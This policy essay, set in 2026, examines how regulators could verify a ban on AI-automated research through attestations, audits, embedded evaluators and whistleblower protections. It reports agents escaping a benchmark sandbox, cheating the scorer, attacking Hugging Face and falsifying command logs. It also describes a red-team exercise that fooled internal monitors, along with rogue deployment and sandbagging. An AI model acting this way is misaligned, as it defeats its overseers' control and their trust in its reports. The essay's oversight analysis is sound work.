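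Predictions often get more protection. A 1995 law protects a forward-looking statement from private lawsuits if the company labels it as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. But the law excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic can't rely on it for the "entirely by itself" claim, though a separate judge-made doctrine protects predictions accompanied by specific warnings. If the company repeats the claim to shareholders next year with suitable warnings, the 1995 law will probably apply.

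If false claims about automation had inflated the offering price and the shares then fell 10% below it, investors would lose about $7.9 billion on 956 million shares. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to check what the company told investors about Claude, whether or not an AI regulator would ever read it.

### Checking one statement against another

Under a ban on automated research, a developer would want investors to think AI does a lot of its research and the regulator to think it does little. The regulator can exploit this by collecting what the developer tells each audience about the same activity in the same period.

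Anthropic's recent statements show how the comparison might work:

| Date in 2026 | Audience | Claim | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Public | Claude leads 26% of research and development, under human supervision | The ratings and the records behind them |
| 26 October | Investors | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September | The definition of a contribution, and the code history |
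| 2 November | Investors | The company doesn't expect to be able to let Claude build frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight | Internal plans and the approval rules for agents |
| 10 November | Investors | Mythos moved Claude to AMD chips in three days, almost unaided | Agent transcripts and engineers' working hours |
| 10 November | Investors | Claude will find compute multipliers by itself | Forecasts and research plans from that time |

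In September, the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported that Claude was not yet working completely autonomously. The AMD claim is close to a statement that Claude had worked that way on at least one engineering project. Anthropic might reply that an engineer set the goal and approved the result, which would make this an ordinary case of Claude leading the work. The company would then have explained to the regulator that "basically no human intervention" can still include a person setting the goal and approving the result.

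The figures for code output also need an explanation. Anthropic said earlier that the amount of code a typical engineer merged each day had grown about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The prospectus puts the average for July to September at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. The difference could also come from how they were calculated, because a few engineers running hundreds of agents can raise an average without changing what a typical engineer does.

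A mismatch like this gives a regulator a reason to ask for the underlying records, but doesn't prove that either statement is false. Once company lawyers know that a regulator reads the investor material, they may make both sets of statements equally vague, though that would be harder for claims that help to sell the shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls closing the loop Anthropic's core business plan and takes the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

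Someone also has to be able to compare what a developer tells regulators with what it tells investors. The summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California are confidential, so investors and journalists can't check them against a prospectus. A regulator that receives the summaries can make the comparison, because prospectuses are public.

### False statements to governments

Under SB 53, frontier developers may not make false or misleading claims on material points about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their published safety framework. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can sue. The company, not the person who wrote the statement, pays the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

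Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, based on thezvi's figure of $16.8 billion for its third-quarter revenue. But what the rule covers matters more than the size of the penalty. A developer might falsely tell California that staff first used a model in research on 1 June, when they began on 1 March. That isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general would have to connect it to the company's risk management or to a promise in its framework.

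A broader federal offence, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, covers anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is generally five years in prison. The statement needn't be signed or sworn, and hiding a material fact through a trick or scheme also counts. If Congress passed a waiting period and assigned a federal agency to enforce it, section 1001 would cover developers' reports to that agency from the first day. It would not normally cover a report made only to a state.

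A signed certificate is still useful under a federal rule because a named person has to answer an exact question. An executive who signs a statement that no agent used a certain model before a certain date can't later say that nobody asked, or that another department was responsible.

### Several signers from different divisions

Scher proposes that organisations likely to conduct banned research should periodically submit statements from several independent employees, such as five or more from different divisions. Each employee would state that no such research is active or planned. He judges that this would take few resources to introduce but would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. He adds that teaching researchers what the rules forbid would make the statements stronger.

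If a developer needs five signatures instead of one executive's, more people have to lie or be deceived for it to submit a false statement. The requirement also gives an uneasy employee a formal chance to refuse, and an inspector can ask why a division head who signed last quarter won't sign this time.

A competent violator would keep the project secret from the people who sign the statements. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If 50 people in a company that size knew of a secret project, five signers chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% would take roughly 300 signers. If the company chose the signers itself, it could reduce the chance to zero by picking only people who didn't know.

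The inspector should choose signers by what their jobs let them see. A secret training project needs chips, data and access to model files. It would be hard to hide from the people who allocate chips, approve data purchases and control access to the files, at least on the company's own clusters. Each of them could sign only for their own area. For a cluster manager, "I have listed every job that used more than 1,000 chips" is a better statement than "this company is conducting no restricted research", which no one person could know.

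### A sample attestation for a 90-day rule

Suppose a law forbids developers to use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one until 90 days after its training ends, and also forbids such use of copies saved during training. A company's lawyers might offer this statement:

> To the best of my knowledge, the company did not use Model X in frontier AI research during the 90 days after its training ended.

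A regulator would do better to require something longer:

> Training of the model with parameter hash [hash] ended on [date]. The attached inventory lists every saved copy, every model derived from it, and every server that could run any of them. From the first saved copy until 90 days after training ended, no person working for the company, and no AI agent under its control, used any of these models to propose, design, code, run or analyse experiments meant to improve another model, or to write training data for one. An attached list gives all exceptions and borderline cases. Throughout that period, the access settings on every listed server blocked research accounts, including agents' accounts, from these models. Before signing, I ordered a search of the request logs for the uses described above. I attach the method, the results, all known gaps in the logs, and signed statements from the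 heads of research, computing, data and security.

The two versions give different answers in several plausible cases:

| What happened | Short version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher used a copy saved two weeks before training ended, then stopped | True | False |
| An agent running an older model passed research questions to the new one | Arguable | False |
| The new model wrote practice problems, but nobody has trained on them yet | Arguable | False |
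| The new model fixed a security flaw in the training software and also made training faster | Arguable | True only if the list includes the case |
| A team used the new model on a server the signer had never heard of | True, because the signer didn't know | False, and the inventory is incomplete |

The phrase "meant to improve another model" is still somewhat vague because it depends on intent, and staff will disagree about whether it covers security fixes, evaluations and general software tools. The longer version therefore requires the signer to disclose borderline cases instead of deciding them. Leaving out a case that staff had discussed in writing would then be good evidence of dishonesty. But a company could bury the important case among ten thousand harmless ones, so the regulator would need to limit the length of the list or require the company to rank the cases by computing power.

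The signer's lack of knowledge is harder to fix. If OpenAI's leaders had signed an honest statement in July, it would not have revealed the message board that one of their teams had seen in May. Similarly, Anthropic told investors that it had not always promptly identified significant accelerations in its research and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. An executive who can't tell that research has sped up may also not know which model caused it.

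Paragraphs 3 and 4 follow Sarbanes-Oxley in making the officer vouch for the controls as well as the result. An executive who signs without having ordered a search has made a false statement even if no violation took place. Prosecutors can also rely on the rule of willful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it. Prison would be unjust for an officer who searched in good faith and missed a violation, but the law could still require the officer to repay that year's bonus, as section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley does for false accounts. Executives would then have a reason to pay for better logs.

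A company can also break the rule through an AI agent without any person choosing to break it or knowing about it. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to find a cheaper way to train models, and the agent picks the new model from a menu because it scores highest. The words "no AI agent under its control" make the statement false in that case, but a prosecutor would still struggle to show that the signer knew. Paragraph 3 is more useful here because it concerns a setting that a person can check in advance. If the block was missing, the inspector doesn't have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

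Agents would probably carry out the log search too, since no executive could read millions of transcripts. The new model shouldn't search for evidence of its own use, particularly since Anthropic has recorded a model trying to pass off code it wrote as a person's. A different model could do the search, and the inspector could first plant, say, ten known violations in a copy of the logs. If the search found only six, the signer would have to report that with the other results.

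## Outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies

An executive can honestly sign a certificate that turns out to be wrong, so someone independent has to check it against the company's records. METR, the nonprofit that later measured Anthropic's acceleration, published several reviews in 2026 that drew on non-public material from frontier developers. Three of them, from May and August, are a useful guide to what companies will let outsiders see and on what terms, although METR did not assess in any of them whether a developer had broken a limit on AI research.

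### Anthropic's claim about automated research

On 8 May METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR asked whether the evidence supported this.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would therefore have given the same answer.

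Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result.

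METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up massively if AI systems ran every experiment and people only set the overall direction. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence outside the Risk Report, such as METR's own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous science.

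Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and an internal review of the Risk Report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this material from the public. Anthropic's nondisclosure agreement with METR allowed it to redact sensitive passages or veto publication, but it did neither. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey claim.

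The review did not cover Mythos Preview, Anthropic's more capable model. It took 63 days from the first shared document to publication, so an auditor working at that speed would report on a 60-day waiting period after it had ended.

### Internal agents at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of 19 May assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information such as how staff used the models.

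METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought current models would find the same tricks very difficult, because they do their hardest reasoning in text that a monitor can read.

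This is less reassuring about a ban on AI research. A manager who wants to break a rule can plan in conversation, just as the researcher could plan in private notes. METR's conclusion about large rogue deployments also depends on the company looking for them, but the company itself may be hiding a prohibited project.

METR wrote a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. These terms were better than Anthropic's general veto, but outsiders still can't assess evidence that a company withheld.

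### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software hacking problems. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

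OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR (2026), OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the investigators back in early August, after they asked how it had assembled the datasets, and again in mid-August, after they reported that the data were incomplete. On the last visit, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. If the investigators had accepted the first selection, they would have written a weaker report without knowing how much was missing.

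They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours of finding one another, the agents had a method that produced the answer to any task in the benchmark. The agents mistakenly reasoned that the automatic scorer might fail them for cheating, and the most common reason in their transcripts for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

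*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the record of a command, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. The examples were simple tests that a reader would easily notice. Agents also altered some action logs, but the investigators did not see them successfully edit the source from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. An auditor who reads agent logs therefore needs to know where the original copy is and whether agents can write to it.

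The investigators also used AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. That model had taken a small part in the attack, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. An auditor could reduce this risk by having another developer's model summarize the same transcripts and a person read a sample of both sets of summaries.

OpenAI kept much of the incident outside the investigation. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced that the security firm CrowdStrike was among the advisers helping it validate what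 the models had done inside its network and to others.

OpenAI could redact the published text. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit. The letter also cited nearly 20,000 posts, which researchers found later, as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

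### What an auditor would sample

An auditor checking a limit on AI research could begin by finding out when staff and agents first used each model. The public announcement can come weeks later. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The auditor can then use the experiment queue to find which jobs ran while the model was in use, and the agent logs to see what the model contributed to them.

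| Record | What the auditor should draw | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Model access dates | First use of every saved copy, by people and by agents | The developer may list only the finished model |
| Experiment queue | Jobs picked at random, including cancelled and deleted ones | Whoever launched a job also wrote its description |
| Agent logs | Full transcripts of the chosen jobs, from the original store | An agent or employee may have changed a copy |
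| Permission settings | Current settings and every change since the last audit | Staff can tighten the settings just before a visit |
| Staff interviews | People from the teams that ran the chosen jobs | Staff may not know what their agents did |

Narrowing the search matters more than drawing a large sample. Suppose ten of a developer's 100,000 jobs in a quarter broke the rule. If the auditor reads 300 jobs chosen at random, the chance of including any of the ten is about 3%. If access records show that only 2,000 jobs involved the restricted model, and all ten are among them, reading 300 jobs chosen at random from those 2,000 raises the chance to about 80%. The auditor should still draw some jobs from the other 98,000, in case the access records are wrong.

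Interviews work best when they concern particular jobs. For example, an auditor can ask a researcher, "Who chose the three settings in this experiment?" and compare the answer with the transcript. The auditor, not a manager, should choose whom to interview, and should speak to them alone.

An auditor can also test the developer's own controls. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have robust tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse computing power. With permission from a senior executive, an auditor could have an agent launch a harmless experiment under a false description and see how long the developer takes to notice. If nobody notices, the absence of earlier alerts is very weak evidence that no prohibited experiments took place.

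### Unexplained capability gains

Evaluators can also test the finished model. If a new model is much better than its declared training can explain, the developer may have left something out. Evaluators test successive models on the same tasks, with the same tools and time limits, and compare the improvement with a forecast based on the declared computing power and the developer's past progress. In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic report measures such as algorithmic efficiency over time, which would make such forecasts easier.

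Suppose a developer's models have gained 8 points on some index for every tenfold increase in training computation, and another 10 points a year from better methods. Its next model comes six months later and uses twice the computation. The expected gain is

8 × log₁₀ 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.4 points

If the model gains 13 points, 5.6 are unexplained. Suppose earlier forecasts for this developer typically missed by 2.5 points (one standard deviation). The gap is then 2.2 standard deviations, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 models. A regulator that tested 20 models a year would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the forecast would be less reliable, because it would rest on only a few earlier models.

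A gap too large to be chance doesn't show that AI systems did prohibited research, because other causes could produce the same score. A human researcher may have found a better training method, or the company may have bought better data. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have cheated, as METR found in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

A developer can also break the rule without its models scoring higher on tests. It might use a method its agents discovered to train an equally good model more cheaply, or a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. A normal score is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

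An auditor can ask the developer what caused an unexplained gain. The developer can list what it changed since the last model and estimate how much each change contributed. The auditor can then have small models trained with and without the largest changes, and read the experiment records to find out who proposed them. If the listed changes account for 12 of the 13 points, and the records show researchers developing them over several months, the inquiry can end. If the listed changes account for only seven points, the auditor has grounds to ask for more of the queue and for the records of other clusters.

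### Embedded evaluators and nuclear inspectors

Short visits leave long periods unobserved. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's November outline would make such evaluators part of federal law.

Outsiders have since published work from inside both companies. METR's stay at Anthropic, which produced the estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast, ended on 29 October. It began a month before the pledge and so did not result from it, but it shows what this kind of access can produce. At OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the system that monitors internal agents for misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.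 Both stays were temporary and depended on the company's consent.

Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work under much stronger terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own employees at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission generally moves inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff, and it publishes their findings.

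Inspectors stationed on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had developed over years while resident inspectors worked at the site.

An AI developer would be harder to watch than a reactor. A reactor stays in one building, and an inspector can check its temperature and pressure against the limits in its licence. Research jobs can move between data centres in minutes, and there are no agreed limits to compare them with. A large developer also has tens of thousands of agents running at once, so two residents could read only a tiny sample of their work. The residents' main advantage over a visiting auditor would be that they could look at the queue on any day, before anyone could tidy it, and ask about a job while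 the people who ran it still remembered why.

### Audit laws and bills

Illinois will be the first of the states discussed here to require outside audits, which SB 315 mandates annually starting in 2028. Their usefulness for detecting prohibited research will depend on which requirements the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework would report a violation of a waiting period only if the framework included one.

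Two California bills deal with AI auditors. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would have set up a state register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' models. A developer could then have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage.

At the federal level, the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Unless the signatories also agree on how to choose the auditor, each could pick a lenient one. Congress could set the selection method in legislation such as the Frontier Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*,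 by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, recommends that Congress use METR's four-company exercise as a model, with periodic assessments of whole companies and no right for the companies to approve the final report.

### Who selects, who pays and who publishes

METR accepts free access and tokens from developers but no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied tokens worth about $400,000 at the prices it charges customers. METR's main funding comes from elsewhere. In August it announced it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it.

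Losing access would hurt evaluators more. METR's *Featured Research* labels every assessment from August 2025 onwards "Partnership". A company that dislikes one review can decline the next or narrow its scope, and the evaluator knows this when writing. This seems to have done little to soften METR's conclusions, since it told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate and later that its public report understated the acceleration. But a rule also has to work with evaluators who are less willing to displease the companies they assess.

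Company boards could make some of these choices instead of managers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of the August Risk Report. It had not done so when Zvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, though METR later reviewed parts of it by agreement with Anthropic.

Nuclear plants pay for their inspections through fees, but the NRC sets the fees, assigns the inspectors and decides what to publish. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way and choose the auditor itself. METR wants a company's only right over publication to be redacting sensitive information. A regulator could require companies to mark each redaction visibly, and could receive the full text under confidentiality rules.

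Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, doubts that governments should write the standards for auditors to apply. He argues that nobody yet knows what good practice is, that the technology changes faster than an agency can revise its rules, and that a mandate could lock in whatever companies do now. In 2025 he proposed that governments license several private bodies, each with its own standards, and let developers choose which to join. Members would get protection from some lawsuits. If a body turned out to be negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and all its members would lose that protection.

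METR's reviews lend some support to his worry about premature standards, because their methods and terms of access changed from one review to the next. Competing bodies could try different ways of reading logs or choosing samples, and drop those that failed. But bodies that depend on developers for members might also compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Protection from lawsuits is also a weak incentive to join, because prohibited research inside a company may harm nobody who could sue. A developer that planned to break a waiting period could decline to join, so a ban would still need auditors with a legal right to enter.

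## Whistleblowers

An auditor who samples a few hundred jobs may not pick the one that broke the rule, but an employee who worked on that job could identify it. But in 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose a lot of money if they wanted to stay free to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

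In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, they asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. They also asked them to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to punish staff who go public after official channels fail.

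A month later, Reuters obtained a complaint that OpenAI employees had sent to the SEC. Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024) reports that the complaint alleged the company had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower awards. An SEC rule already barred companies from obstructing reports to the agency, so such a term in staff agreements was probably unlawful if the allegation was correct. The SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint.

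Dropping the agreements did not solve the other problem the open letter raised. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and the risks that worried the signatories came from activity that was legal. If an engineer had learned in 2024 that agents were designing a new model with no human review, she would have had no violation to report, and telling a journalist could have broken her confidentiality agreement.

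### Protections in California, the EU and Congress

A ban would by itself give an engineer who saw prohibited work a breach of the law to report. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. SB 53 extended this protection to reports of some dangers that break no law. The EU now protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, and Congress is considering a broader bill.

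| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act reports | Federal: AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection since August 2026 | Pending in early November 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and contractors |
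| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security gaps that could allow theft |
| Lawful but dangerous acts | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Generally not | Yes |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Employer, national authorities, the AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
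| Remedy for retaliation | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees | Interim relief and compensation through national courts | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers that break no law, but it is unclear which employees. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. An engineer who launches training runs might not be covered under either reading. She would also have to connect what she saw to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

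Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections during negotiations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The protections therefore exclude outside evaluators and many of the people developers hire to test their models.

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. According to the statute as FindLaw reproduces it, the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can block the dismissal in the meantime, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from reporting. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a large developer.

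Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an executive later signs a false attestation, the reports shared each quarter could help prove what the executive knew.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can report anonymously. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people, including contractors and shareholders, who report breaches of the AI Act. But the Act doesn't restrict automated AI research, so a report about such research would matter mainly if the developer had hidden it from the AI Office. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but European law probably wouldn't protect her if her American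 employer dismissed her.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Sayidali and colleagues think the bill would probably have protected an employee who had foreseen OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and warned the government, but that it's unclear whether current law would have.

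The remedy could be slow. Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court only after 180 days without a final decision, twice as long as Amodei's longest proposed wait. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, wants Congress to add injunctions like California's and to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

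Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed almost the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither route succeeds by January, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

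### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, dispute the company's account. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though the company was "firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*).

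Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

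Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had needed the access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. In a joint letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

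OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. It didn't identify the information involved. METR declined to comment.

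The dispute reveals a gap in the laws above, although it is not about prohibited AI research and these statements do not settle who is right. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists private evaluators such as METR among those to whom employees may safely report. Korbak's warnings to his own managers might qualify under SB 53 if he had reasonable cause to believe they concerned a catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to host embedded evaluators, who will learn little if staff are afraid to answer their questions. A regulator could require each hosting agreement to list what employees may tell the evaluators, and could treat those conversations as protected reports.

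### What a reward could be based on

Laws against retaliation at best restore what a whistleblower has lost. The SEC also pays people who report securities violations. It offers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher, who recommends the programme as a model. The federal AI bill includes no such rewards.

A similar scheme for AI would need large fines, because the award is a percentage of the fine. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000. For the award to match the $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, the fine would have to be between $6.7 million and $20 million. An employee who saw only a one in four chance of success might want an award four times as large.

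Congress could tie fines to the cost of the computing used in a violation, but this would work badly for small experiments. Those in Barnett's study would cost up to about $2,100 in chip rental, so a fine of ten times the cost would produce a whistleblower award of at most $6,300. Revenue is a better basis. A fine of 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be $168 million, and the award would be between $17 million and $50 million. If a regulator halted a training run without imposing a fine, the government would have to pay a fixed award from public funds.

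Existing reward schemes may cover a few cases. The SEC could reward someone who revealed that a developer had misled investors about its research. The False Claims Act allows a person to sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. An employee might use the Act if, to win a federal contract, a developer had falsely certified that it obeyed a ban.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

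Human witnesses have exposed treaty violations before. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products.

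In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but Western scientists argued for years about which explanation was right.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Britain and the United States could then confront Soviet leaders with details, and British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied further evidence. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme that year.

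Pasechnik could explain what the buildings were for. Analysts could not tell this from satellite photographs, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines resembles one that grows them for weapons. An inspector with only power readings from a computing cluster would similarly struggle to tell what the cluster is being used for. But Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the treaty took effect, even though the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

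Suppose 1,000 of those people knew that their work broke the treaty. One decisive defection in 14 years would then be a yearly rate of one for every 14,000 people who knew. If AI researchers spoke up at that rate, there would be about a 0.5% chance that any of 300 who knew of a breach would report it within 90 days. They would probably be far more willing, because a Soviet scientist risked prison and had to escape abroad, while an American researcher can resign and call a lawyer. However, Alibek said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, and AI researchers who think a rival is ignoring the same ban may similarly see little reason to report their own company.

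### Visits that every employee makes

Baker and colleagues designed a reporting system for countries that might spy on their own researchers. Staff in relevant jobs would regularly visit an office that the inspecting body controls, because encrypted messages are of little use if the employer has tampered with the computer or a camera is filming the screen. Every visit would last equally long, whether or not the visitor had anything to report. If 200 people each spent 20 minutes there every quarter, the employer could not tell from the attendance list who had reported something.

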